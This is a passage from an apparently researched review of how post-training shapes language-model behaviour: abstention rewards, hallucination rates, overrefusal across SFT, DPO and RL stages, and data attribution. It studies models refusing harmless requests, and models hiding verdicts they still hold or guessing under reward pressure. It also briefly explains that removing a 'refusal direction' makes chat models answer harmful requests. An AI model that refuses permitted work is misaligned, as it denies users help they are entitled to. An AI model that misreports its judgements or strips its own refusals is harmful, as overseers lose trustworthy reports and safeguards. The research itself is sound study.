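Bottman and Oblomkov found that rewards can also overshoot when a model checks code. Their models earned a small reward for calling a program correct, whether or not it was, and a larger reward for calling it buggy and giving an input that made it fail. When the reward for exposing a bug was too small, models tended to call buggy programs correct, and when it was too large, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In a related logic task, a simple classifier could still read the right verdict from the activations of a model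 that had stopped giving it, so the model had not lost the information.

The size of the reward matters in less extreme cases too. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could substantially reduce wrong answers with little loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. To find such a reward, a developer would have to measure abstention on answerable questions as well as wrong answers.

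A model can also state its confidence instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained models to give an answer together with a confidence q, and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

$$\text{reward} = C - (q - C)^2$$

A model can be trained to give an answer along with a confidence q between 0 and 1, for a reward of C − (q − C)², where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence. Training with this reward improved calibration compared with rewarding correctness alone.

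*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the method still left models overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones. Supervised fine-tuning on calibrated confidence before reinforcement learning reduced both errors and took 6.9% as many GPU-hours as the reinforcement learning.

### How much leading models guess

Leading models now differ in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from several fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. In autumn 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The GPT and Claude models ran at maximum effort and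 the Gemini models at high effort.

The main Artificial Analysis score for this test gives one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and minus one for a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus would have ranked higher if the test had subtracted less than about half a point for each wrong answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would also prefer Opus, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

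These results can't show which training stage makes a model guess. A high rate of guessing could come from SFT answers containing facts the model didn't know, from preference judgements that favour definite answers, or from a reward that treats abstentions as errors. A low rate could come from abstention training or from instructions the developer adds to each prompt. The models also differ in size and pretraining data, and their developers have not released the intermediate checkpoints needed to separate these causes.

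## At which stage do models begin to refuse harmless requests?

Base models already refuse some harmful requests, but there is little evidence that most of them refuse harmless ones. In OLMo 3's Instruct models, refusals of harmless requests are most common after SFT and fall sharply during DPO. Other models follow different patterns, and far fewer checkpoints have scores for overrefusal than for sycophancy.

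### Refusals by base models

Models can refuse requests before any fine-tuning, contrary to a common assumption among researchers. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion weights), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's first LLaMA (7 billion). They gave each model 100 harmful instructions in a conversation format and counted replies that opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models built on them. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests.

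Chat training therefore nearly doubled refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. However, the harmless requests seem to have come from Alpaca, whose everyday instructions seldom sound dangerous. We can infer little from the 3% figure about harmless requests that do sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen process.

Base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts, which spread across the web after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But the first LLaMA, whose web data predates that release, still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and under steering it often claimed not to understand the request or to be unable to help. People often write such things online, so ordinary text is probably enough to teach a model some kind of refusal. The more polished refusals of the two newer base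 models may well come from transcripts.

Developers also shape pretraining data in ways that could encourage refusals. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, Lawrence Chan noted that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that some of Qwen2's data came from earlier Qwen models. Another commenter tested Pythia 12B, an older open base model. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant, and 100% when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite. A base model's refusal rate can therefore depend heavily on the role the prompt suggests.

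A low refusal rate in a base model is hard to interpret. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on 60 harmful prompts. The base model refused few of them, and every checkpoint from SFT onwards refused nearly all. SFT may have taught the model to refuse, or it may have brought out a tendency that a different prompt would have revealed in the base model.

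### The refusal direction

Kissane and colleagues also looked inside the models, using a method from Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As with the sycophancy direction, the method takes the difference between two average activations, here for harmful and harmless instructions:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad h' = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

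Here r is the refusal direction, r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and h is an activation while the model reads a prompt or writes a reply. The second formula removes the part of h that lies along r. When Arditi and colleagues removed this part in chat models, the models answered harmful requests that they normally refused. When they added r to the activations instead, the models refused harmless instructions.

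Kissane and colleagues found that adding a direction taken from the chat model to the base model raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. Adding it could also make the base models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, which suggests that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism. Removing it from the first LLaMA did not have this effect, so chat training may have changed more in that model. LLaMA was also less capable than the newer models, which could explain the difference even if ChatGPT transcripts played no role.

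OLMo 2 1B already had a working refusal direction after SFT, and it pointed almost the same way in later checkpoints. Labunets found that removing it reduced refusals less after SFT than after DPO, but he notes that comparing checkpoints doesn't show what any one stage caused.

*Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal, rather than a single one. It also reports that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. If the two are separate, a model could refuse a harmless request either because it misclassifies the request as harmful or because something else triggers the refusal, and these errors would need different fixes.

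*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each category had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Finding a more specific direction is therefore not enough to remove overrefusal without affecting other refusals.

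### Why combined safety scores mislead

Developers usually report one safety score, averaged over several tests, and most of those tests reward refusal. A model that also refuses harmless requests can still score very well on tests that contain only harmful prompts. Ettinger and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with other models, including K2-V2 Instruct, an open model with 70 billion weights. K2-V2 Instruct refused 99.6% of harmful requests written in the style of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also refused 94.3% of harmless requests written in that style.

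The same problem limits what we can learn from *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024), which reports only a combined XSTest accuracy for safe and unsafe prompts at each training stage. XSTest has 250 safe prompts with alarming wording and 200 unsafe ones. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 90.4% after SFT to 92.4% after DPO and 93.3% after RLVR. The SFT model made about 43 errors on the 450 prompts, so it could have refused anywhere from none to about 17% of the safe ones.

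Over the same stages, the 8B model refused fewer harmful prompts on HarmBench and on two sets of jailbreaks, and its average safety score fell from 93.1 to 85.5. It is unlikely to have become better at refusing unsafe prompts only on XSTest, so its gain there probably comes from fewer needless refusals, an improvement hidden by the falling safety average. The 70B model's XSTest accuracy also rose during DPO, from 91.1% to 94.9%, but dropped to 92.4% after RLVR.

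### Harmless prompts from SFT to the final model

For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report results for harmless and harmful prompts separately on one test, WildJailbreak. The harmless prompts are 250 innocent requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The table shows their scores converted to the percentage of prompts refused. The 32B Instruct model is from the later 3.1 release.

| Model | Harmless, after SFT | Harmless, after DPO | Harmless, final | Harmful, after SFT | Harmful, after DPO | Harmful, final |
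|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 11.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| 32B Instruct | 13.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| 7B Think | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 39.0 |
| 32B Think | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 17.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 |

DPO removed most refusals of harmless prompts in both Instruct models. It also made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, especially the 32B model, so part of the improvement comes from refusing less in general. The 7B model's refusal rate fell by about 8 points on both harmless and harmful prompts. RLVR changed refusals of harmless prompts by less than 2 points in every model, or fewer than 5 of the 250 prompts.

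The Think models hardly ever refused a harmless request, but they also answered most of the harmful ones. The Instruct lineage starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, so comparing the 7B scores before and after Instruct SFT shows what that stage added. Refusals rose from 23.4% to 80.9% on harmful prompts and from 0.9% to 11.9% on harmless ones. This is the clearest case of overrefusal appearing at a particular stage, although the model also stopped writing out its reasoning at that stage, which could have contributed. Refusals also rose in a later version of the 32B Think model, from 25.6% to 71.7% on harmful prompts and from 0.3% to 7.7% on harmless ones.

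*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested more kinds of harmless prompts on OLMo 3 7B Instruct and two generations of the Apertus 8B model. The paper is mainly about a multilingual safety dataset, but it includes scores for the developers' own SFT and final checkpoints. The figures are percentages of harmless prompts refused.

| Test | OLMo 3, SFT | OLMo 3, final | Apertus, SFT | Apertus, final | Apertus 1.5, SFT | Apertus 1.5, final |
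|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe part | 10.4 | 3.2 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 19.2 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 13.0 | 8.1 | 25.0 |
| FORTRESS, harmless part | 5.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| OR-Bench | 10.1 | 52.5 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 3.6 | 83.2 |

Overrefusal doesn't always peak at SFT. The first three tests support that pattern in OLMo 3, where training after SFT reduced overrefusal. In the first Apertus model, later training made little difference. In Apertus 1.5, it tripled refusals on JailbreakBench and raised the refusal rate on 750 harmless questions about computer security from 15.4% to 24.9%.

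OR-Bench, another set of prompts for measuring overrefusal, gives the opposite result for OLMo 3, but its scores are hard to trust. Neuwinger and colleagues had a language model check the prompts, and it classified about 20% as harmful. A model that refused only those would score about 20%, but OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint scored 10.1%, even though it gave no unsafe answers to XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts. The scoring may have missed some refusals or counted careful partial answers as compliance. If the wording of refusals changed after SFT, the score could have jumped without a similar change in behaviour. Still, harmful prompts can account for at most about 20 points of the final model's 52.5%, so it seems to refuse many harmless prompts of this kind.

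Base models are even harder to score. For OLMo 3, Llama 3.1 and the first Apertus, fewer than half of the base model's replies to these prompts could be judged. Apertus 1.5 is a surprising exception, as its base model refused 29.6% of XSTest's safe prompts and SFT cut this to 3.6%. SFT seems to have reduced existing overrefusal in that model, though some of the base model's refusals may just be poor answers.

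Nobody has followed overrefusal across hundreds of checkpoints, as Huang and Cai did for sycophancy. Published scores usually cover two or three checkpoints per model and don't include a usable score for the base model. Neuwinger and colleagues didn't test OLMo 3's DPO checkpoint, so their figures can't separate the effects of DPO and RLVR. The scores also come from different judges. On XSTest, Ettinger and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B Instruct's combined accuracy rose by only 1.9 points after SFT, while Neuwinger and colleagues found that refusals of the safe prompts fell by more than two thirds.

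### How the reward treats a needless refusal

Preference training and reinforcement learning can move overrefusal in either direction because the result depends on what a needless refusal costs. Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Helping with a harmful request costs c points, refusing a harmless one costs d points, and the other outcomes cost nothing. Refusing has the higher expected reward when:

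$$p\,c > (1-p)\,d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{d}{c+d}$$

With c = 9 and d = 1, the model does best by refusing any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If d, the penalty for a needless refusal, is 3, the threshold rises to 25%, and the model should answer a request with a 15% chance of being harmful. If there is no penalty for a needless refusal, the model should refuse any request that might be harmful.

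The choice of pairs has a similar effect in DPO. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several assistants on their own safety data, then applied DPO to responses that each model had written. They chose refusals over unsafe answers for harmful prompts, and helpful answers over refusals for harmless ones. For Apertus, 91% of the 58,272 pairs were for harmless prompts, so most of the DPO training pushed against needless refusals.

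Researchers tested Apertus, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 in 60 languages on harmless prompts built from the same templates as harmful ones. From the SFT stage to the DPO stage, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 13.4% to 6.3% in Apertus, from 14.1% to 5.3% in Llama 3.1 and from 28.4% to 19.8% in OLMo 3. All three models still gave unsafe answers to fewer than 3% of harmful prompts. These refusal rates may be too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. The SFT stage had raised OLMo 3's average refusal rate across languages from 2.7% to 28.4%, but its rate in English stayed at 10.3%, so a test only in English would have missed the increase.

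*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of safety training in Hausa, found a larger drop. After SFT on one dataset, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO reduced this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. The paper attributes this result to DPO favouring refusals over compliance, which could explain why the model kept refusing harmful prompts but not why it refused fewer harmless ones.

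Preference pairs can also affect refusals unintentionally. Qwen3-32B was the teacher that wrote many of the chosen responses for OLMo 3 7B Instruct. When Ettinger and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B without written-out reasoning, it refused only 0.7% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts and 25.7% of the harmful ones. The 7B student may have learned to refuse less from this teacher, much as Blank and colleagues found that students learn to capitulate from theirs. Testing this would also require the refusal rate of Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected responses.

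The effect of DPO may also depend on pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that were trained on different data at the end of pretraining. After SFT, they refused harmful requests about equally often. After the same DPO recipe, their refusal rates differed, and the version that had trained on safety data last refused most consistently. Someone comparing checkpoints from only one version would have attributed the whole change to DPO. The experiment covered only harmful requests, so we don't know whether DPO's effect on overrefusal also depends on pretraining.

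Reinforcement learning can make overrefusal much worse. In one experiment in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmless JailbreakBench prompts from 10% to 67% when the harmless training examples came from Alpaca.

OpenAI has tried to avoid this by basing rewards on how a model responds as well as whether it refuses. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), a language model judges whether short statements about each response are true, such as that the response criticises the user's values or contains insulting language, and the reward depends on those judgements. If a user asks about suicide, for example, a sympathetic reply that points to professional help should score higher than a cold refusal. Developers can use the same method against overrefusal by adding a rule that penalises refusing a harmless request.

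OpenAI moved further from the choice between answering and refusing in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes training based on whether the response is safe rather than whether the user seems to mean harm. In SFT, the model learns to reason about the safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards the model for helping the user, either directly or by indirect means such as suggesting a safe alternative.

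This changes which response is best for a doubtful request. Suppose a full answer earns 1 point for helpfulness, a safe partial answer earns 0.6 and a bare refusal earns 0. If the full answer contains slightly risky details that cost 0.2 points, it is still the best response, with 0.8. If the details are dangerous enough to cost 3 points, the partial answer is best. The bare refusal never wins as long as the model can say something safe and useful. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

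OpenAI reports that this training made GPT-5 safer than its predecessor o3 on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and substantially more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI says controlled experiments also showed improvements.

A model trained this way could still overrefuse, even if it is more helpful on doubtful requests. It could give a vague partial answer to a harmless question, which a test that counts only outright refusals would miss. When Neuwinger and colleagues counted only full refusals in Apertus and Llama 3.1, most of the overrefusal they had measured after the SFT stage disappeared, because the models had mostly given partial or hedged answers.

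## What in the safety data makes refusals spread to harmless requests?

Adding more safety data to SFT tends to make a model refuse more harmless requests. The size of the increase depends heavily on the wording of the example refusals and on which harmless prompts appear beside the harmful ones, so developers can often reduce overrefusal without removing safety data.

### More safety data, more refusals

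In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's first LLaMA model on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe response from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. The model trained without these examples gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions, as judged by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2% to 5% of the data, made its responses much less harmful.

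A model trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of its training data, gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as how to kill weeds. Its scores on general tests barely changed, so a developer who tested only safety and general ability would have missed the problem.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports a similar trend in Meta's own assistant, which needlessly refused more requests as the company mixed in more safety data. Even with all of that data, the rate was only about 0.05% on ordinary prompts, but it was much higher on a set of borderline prompts. The model sometimes misjudged prompts with words that are common in unsafe text, such as "bomb". More safety data therefore mainly affected harmless requests that looked harmful.

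How large a share of safety data is too much depends on the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models with 8 billion weights needed a higher share of safety data than models with 70 billion to become about as safe. A share that works for a large model may therefore be too low to make a small one safe.

In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on 100,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data, varying the share of safety data from 0% to 100%. The false refusal rate rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% at 40% and 97% at 100%. This is weak evidence about the effect of the amount of safety data, because a model fine-tuned without any should not refuse 63% of harmless prompts. The paper also defines the rate oddly, as the "precision" of rejecting harmless prompts.

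The same researchers have better evidence that safety data is repetitive. In three public safety datasets, 5% to 15% of the two-word sequences in the responses were distinct, compared with 21% in general instruction data. Adding more safety data therefore often means repeating the same few stock phrases.

### Harmless words that come to predict refusal

Suppose the safety data includes the question "How can I kill my neighbour's dog?" with a refusal as the response. A user later asks "How can I kill a Python process?", an ordinary question about stopping a program. The two questions share their first four words, and the data doesn't mark which part of the first question was the reason for the refusal.

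A simple count shows what the data implies about each word or phrase w:

$$\text{refusal share}(w) = \frac{R(w)}{R(w) + A(w)}$$

Here R(w) is the number of training prompts containing w that are paired with a refusal, and A(w) is the number paired with an answer. If 40 refused prompts contain "kill" and no answered prompt does, the share is 100%. Adding 22,000 recipes and essay topics without the word leaves it at 100%. Adding 40 answered prompts about how to kill weeds, time and computer processes lowers it to 50%, and the model then has to use the rest of the prompt to decide whether to refuse. This is a simplified illustration, since a real model weighs many words together, but it shows why a few well-chosen harmless examples could reduce overrefusal more than many unrelated ones.

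*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested this idea. The researchers define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after the harmful intent is removed. For instance, GPT-4o rewrote a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents as one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. The researchers then took a version of Llama 3 that had no safety training and fine-tuned it to refuse harmful prompts. After a run that also included harmless examples, the model refused 71% of the triggers, up from 4% before training. It refused only 45% of versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to drop most of the original details, such as a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

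The researchers next compared two sets of harmless training examples, about 22,000 from Alpaca and 248 made from the triggers. The table gives the percentages of harmless prompts refused and harmful prompts answered.

| Test | Before safety training | With Alpaca examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: everyday requests (Koala) | 5 | 57 | 21 |
| Harmless: JailbreakBench | 10 | 96 | 56 |
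| Harmless: school mathematics | 0 | 96 | 1 |
| Harmless: database questions | 1 | 99 | 5 |
| Harmful: SORRY-Bench | 86 | 1 | 8 |
| Harmful: JailbreakBench | 80 | 0 | 3 |

The 248 matched examples led to far fewer needless refusals but a few more answers to harmful prompts. The pattern was similar in a Qwen2.5 model. It also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model refused 18% of harmless JailbreakBench prompts when trained with matched examples and 67% with Alpaca. The tradeoff was clearer there, since in another test the model answered 9.7% of the harmful prompts with matched examples and 0.3% with Alpaca.

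The harmless examples have to match the harmful prompts closely. When the researchers let GPT-4o drop one detail from each matched example, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55%. When it could drop any number of details, they rose to 60%, about the same as with Alpaca. The number of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts answered fell by roughly half in both cases. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from the overlap with the harmful prompts and not just from including harmless examples.

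The Alpaca result is surprising, however, because a model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions refused 96% of school mathematics problems, while the models that Bianchi and colleagues trained on a similar mix still responded to ordinary instructions. The training setup, perhaps the weight it gave to refusals, probably made the problem unusually severe, so matched examples may help less in a typical mix. Even with matched examples, both models refused more harmless prompts after SFT than before on every test except one, where Qwen refused none either time.

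Matched examples of this kind may not help with the Python question. The method keeps only the harmless parts of a harmful prompt, so the question about the dog might become one about calming a noisy dog. That would teach the model to answer questions about neighbours and dogs, but not that "kill" can be harmless.

### The refusal statement and the reasons

The wording of the responses matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split safety responses into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons that follow. A response with only the reasons still withholds help. For example, one of their models responded to a question about blowing up a house by explaining that this is illegal and dangerous, without saying that it refused.

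The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the responses to the harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 60% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones when trained on a statement followed by reasons, and 35% when trained on the reasons alone. The share of harmful prompts it answered stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The two versions were about equally safe on four sets of jailbreaks. Models with 70 and 72 billion weights also refused far fewer harmless prompts when trained on reasons alone.

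Kim and Kim also varied the amount of safety data, so their study is the most useful test of the belief that too much safety data causes overrefusal. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused with 256 and with 2,048 safety examples.

| Base model | Statement only | Statement and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 → 82 | 60 → 66 | 35 → 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 → 57 | 48 → 52 | 24 → 34 |
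| Gemma 2 9B | 46 → 61 | 52 → 57 | 32 → 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58 → 81 | 53 → 63 | 29 → 44 |

More data increased needless refusals in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But in every model, training on 2,048 examples that gave only reasons caused fewer needless refusals than training on 256 examples with a refusal statement. None of these versions answered more than 6% of the harmful prompts in either test.

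Refusal statements probably make refusals spread to harmless requests because the same few words fit every harmful prompt. A model can learn when to produce them from surface features such as the word "kill". A reason for refusing, such as cruelty to animals, fits only some harmful prompts, so the model has to use more of the request to predict it. Given a harmful prompt, Llama 3.1 8B was almost certain of its first token after training with refusal statements, but much less certain after training on reasons alone.

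Several further experiments support this explanation:

- *A neutral opening.* Starting every safety response with "Thank you for asking!" and then giving the reasons raised Llama's needless refusals from 35% to 55%. A fixed opening can therefore do much of the harm even if it doesn't express a refusal.
- *Varied wording.* Using 15 different refusal statements lowered the rate from 60% to 45% in Llama. It also helped Mistral and Qwen but not Gemma, and Mistral then answered about 10% of harmful prompts, up from 1% or less.
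- *Shorter reasons.* Llama refused only 31% of harmless prompts after training on just the first sentence of the reasons, which was about as long as a refusal statement. The length of the response therefore can't explain the difference.

In another experiment, the researchers added the refusal statement only to responses whose prompts contained a chosen word, such as "kill" or "shoot". When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, down from 88%. But refusals also increased on prompts about other topics. Answers to harmless prompts about money fell from 60% to 42% when the chosen word was "drug", "kill", "steal" or "shoot", and to 36% when it was "money". This weakens the researchers' conclusion that each statement mainly affected prompts with its own word. With 50 prompts per word, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

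Reasons that named the requested action, as in "counterfeiting money is illegal", led to fewer needless refusals than reasons that called it "this kind of behavior". In Llama, the rate of needless refusals was 25% with specific reasons and 37% with vague ones. But with specific reasons, all four models also answered more of the harmful prompts, an increase of 1 to 5 percentage points.

Kim and Kim's refusal rates are high partly because their judge counted any response with an apology or disclaimer as a refusal, even if the model went on to answer. The instructions for human raters had no such rule. The judge still agreed well with the raters, but the researchers checked this only on responses from a model trained on reasons alone, and those responses probably contained few apologies. The rule may therefore exaggerate the advantage of training on reasons alone, because a response that begins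 with "I'm sorry" counts as a refusal even when it goes on to give useful help, and other models may have learned to begin that way.

### Thinking before refusing

A model can also learn to give its reasons before it refuses. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 base models with 2 to 70 billion weights on 1,800 general examples and 200 safety examples. In one version, the safety responses were ordinary refusals. In the others, each refusal followed a short reflection on the request, written by the base model or by GPT-4.

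Reflections from GPT-4 reduced refusals of XSTest's safe prompts in all 15 models, by 2 to 32 percentage points. Llama 2 70B's refusal rate fell the most, from 36% to 4%, and the model still answered none of XSTest's harmful prompts. No model's rate of answering harmful prompts rose by more than 3 points. The base models' own reflections also helped, but usually less.

Si and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 7B with reflections in different shares of the safety examples, then gave each version the question about killing a Python process. The version trained without reflections refused to assist with "illegal or harmful activities". With reflections in half of the examples, the model answered that killing a Python process was generally not recommended and suggested restarting the computer. With reflections in all of them, it identified the question as one about programming, then explained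 how to use the "kill" command. The safety prompts were the same each time, so the difference came from the training responses.

The reflection also moves the refusal statement away from the start of the response, which may account for some of the improvement. When Kim and Kim moved the statement from the start to the end and left the reasons almost unchanged, needless refusals fell from 60% to 44% in Llama 3.1 8B and also fell in the other three models. An experiment could separate the two effects by replacing the reflection with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

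Prompting a model to think before it answers has had mixed results. Si and colleagues found that telling released assistants to explain a question before answering it reduced needless refusals, for example from 16% to 6% in Llama 2 7B. Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" when prompting their own fine-tuned models and found no consistent improvement. The instructions and models differed, but the second result suggests that thinking first doesn't reliably undo what a model learned from stock refusals.

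### Harmless examples that look harmful

The most direct way to teach a model that "kill" can be harmless is to train it on harmless prompts that use the word. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 16,000 prompts on 44 sensitive topics that seem harmful but aren't. One language model wrote the prompts, another judged whether they were safe, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of several other models refused. The training responses describe the safe and unsafe ways to read the request, help with the safe one and warn about the unsafe one.

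Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on 12,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The Tülu 3 data already includes refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that the two largest models refused outright and the percentage of harmful prompts that they answered unsafely.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, without | Llama 3 8B, with | Qwen2.5 7B, without | Qwen2.5 7B, with |
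|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: FalseReject | 42.6 | 1.2 | 34.5 | 0.8 |
| Harmless: OR-Bench, hard prompts | 55.4 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 22.5 |
| Harmful: SORRY-Bench | 5.3 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 5.3 |

Both models refused fewer harmless prompts and became slightly safer. The OR-Bench results better show how far the drop in refusals carries over to other kinds of prompts, because the FalseReject test prompts come from the same process as the training prompts. But Neuwinger and colleagues checked OR-Bench and found that some of its prompts may really be harmful, so answering more of them is not always an improvement.

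The same kind of data had a different effect on models trained to write out their reasoning. After fine-tuning on reasoning examples without FalseReject, Llama 3 8B refused 1.7% of OR-Bench's hard prompts but responded safely to only 17% of the harmful prompts from the AdvBench test. With FalseReject examples that included reasoning, it refused none of those OR-Bench prompts and responded safely to every AdvBench prompt. The added prompts were all meant to be harmless, so the model presumably learned caution from the warnings in the responses.

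These near-perfect scores don't show that the model could tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues counted a safe partial answer as a success on both kinds of prompt, so a model that gave safe partial answers to everything would score 100% on both. For someone who wants to kill a Python process, an explanation of the safe and unsafe meanings of "kill" followed by general advice might be little better than a refusal.

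Meta used borderline examples in both SFT and DPO for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says they helped keep false refusals low. Under Kim and Kim's strict judge, the released Llama 3.1 8B assistant refused 17% of harmless prompts and answered 4% to 7% of harmful ones. It refused fewer harmless prompts than any version they fine-tuned from the same base model, and answered about as many harmful ones as their version with specific reasons. Meta's training differed in many other ways, so the borderline examples may explain only part of this result.

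## Can these behaviours be traced to particular training examples?

In the experiments on safety data, the researchers knew in advance which examples to change. A developer usually knows only that the finished model flatters users, invents facts or refuses too often, and has to look for the cause among hundreds of thousands of examples. Data attribution can find the cause when a small, distinctive group of examples is responsible. For broader assistant habits, removing the examples that data attribution ranks highest has mostly worked no better than removing random ones.

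### Scoring an example's effect

The surest way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it, but nobody can afford to do this for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Let φ measure the behaviour, for instance as the log-probability of a set of flattering replies. The influence of a training example z is:

$$I(z) = -\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

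Here θ̂ is the trained weights and L is the training loss. The last factor, the gradient of the loss on z, measures how that loss changes with the weights. H is the curvature of the total loss, and its inverse converts the gradient into how far the weights would move if z counted slightly more in training. The first factor converts this movement into a change in behaviour. A positive score means that counting z more in training would strengthen the behaviour. Removing z from a training set of n examples would change the behaviour by an estimated −I(z)/n.

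In a simple case, the "model" is a single number that training sets to the average of ten examples, using squared error as the loss. The average is 5, and one example is 14. Its influence on the average is 14 − 5 = 9, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower the average by 9/10 = 0.9. The true drop is 1, because the other nine examples average 4.

The estimate is much rougher for a language model. The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best solution, which large networks don't have. H also has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it.

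Another difficulty is choosing φ. If φ measures the probability of one particular reply, the method often picks out training examples that share the reply's words but not its attitude. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead measured the model's activation along a direction v for a trait. One test reply encouraged violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training text about legal terms and tax relief, while the new method linked it to text about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories.

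Two cheaper scores follow from this method if one ignores the curvature and assumes that a shift in activations on a training example causes the same shift on the test prompt:

$$s_{\text{difference}} = v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big], \qquad s_{\text{probe}} = v^{\top} a(x,y)$$

Here, a is the model's activation, x is the training prompt, y is the response in the training data, and y′ is the response the model would have written. The difference score estimates how far the example would pull the model along the direction. The probe score leaves out the model's own response, so it can be high even when the training response would teach the model nothing new. Yang and colleagues used a version of the probe score to rank training data for sycophancy. For 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues needed 57 seconds for the probe score, 142 for the difference score and 1,170 for the full method,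 not counting the time to invert H.

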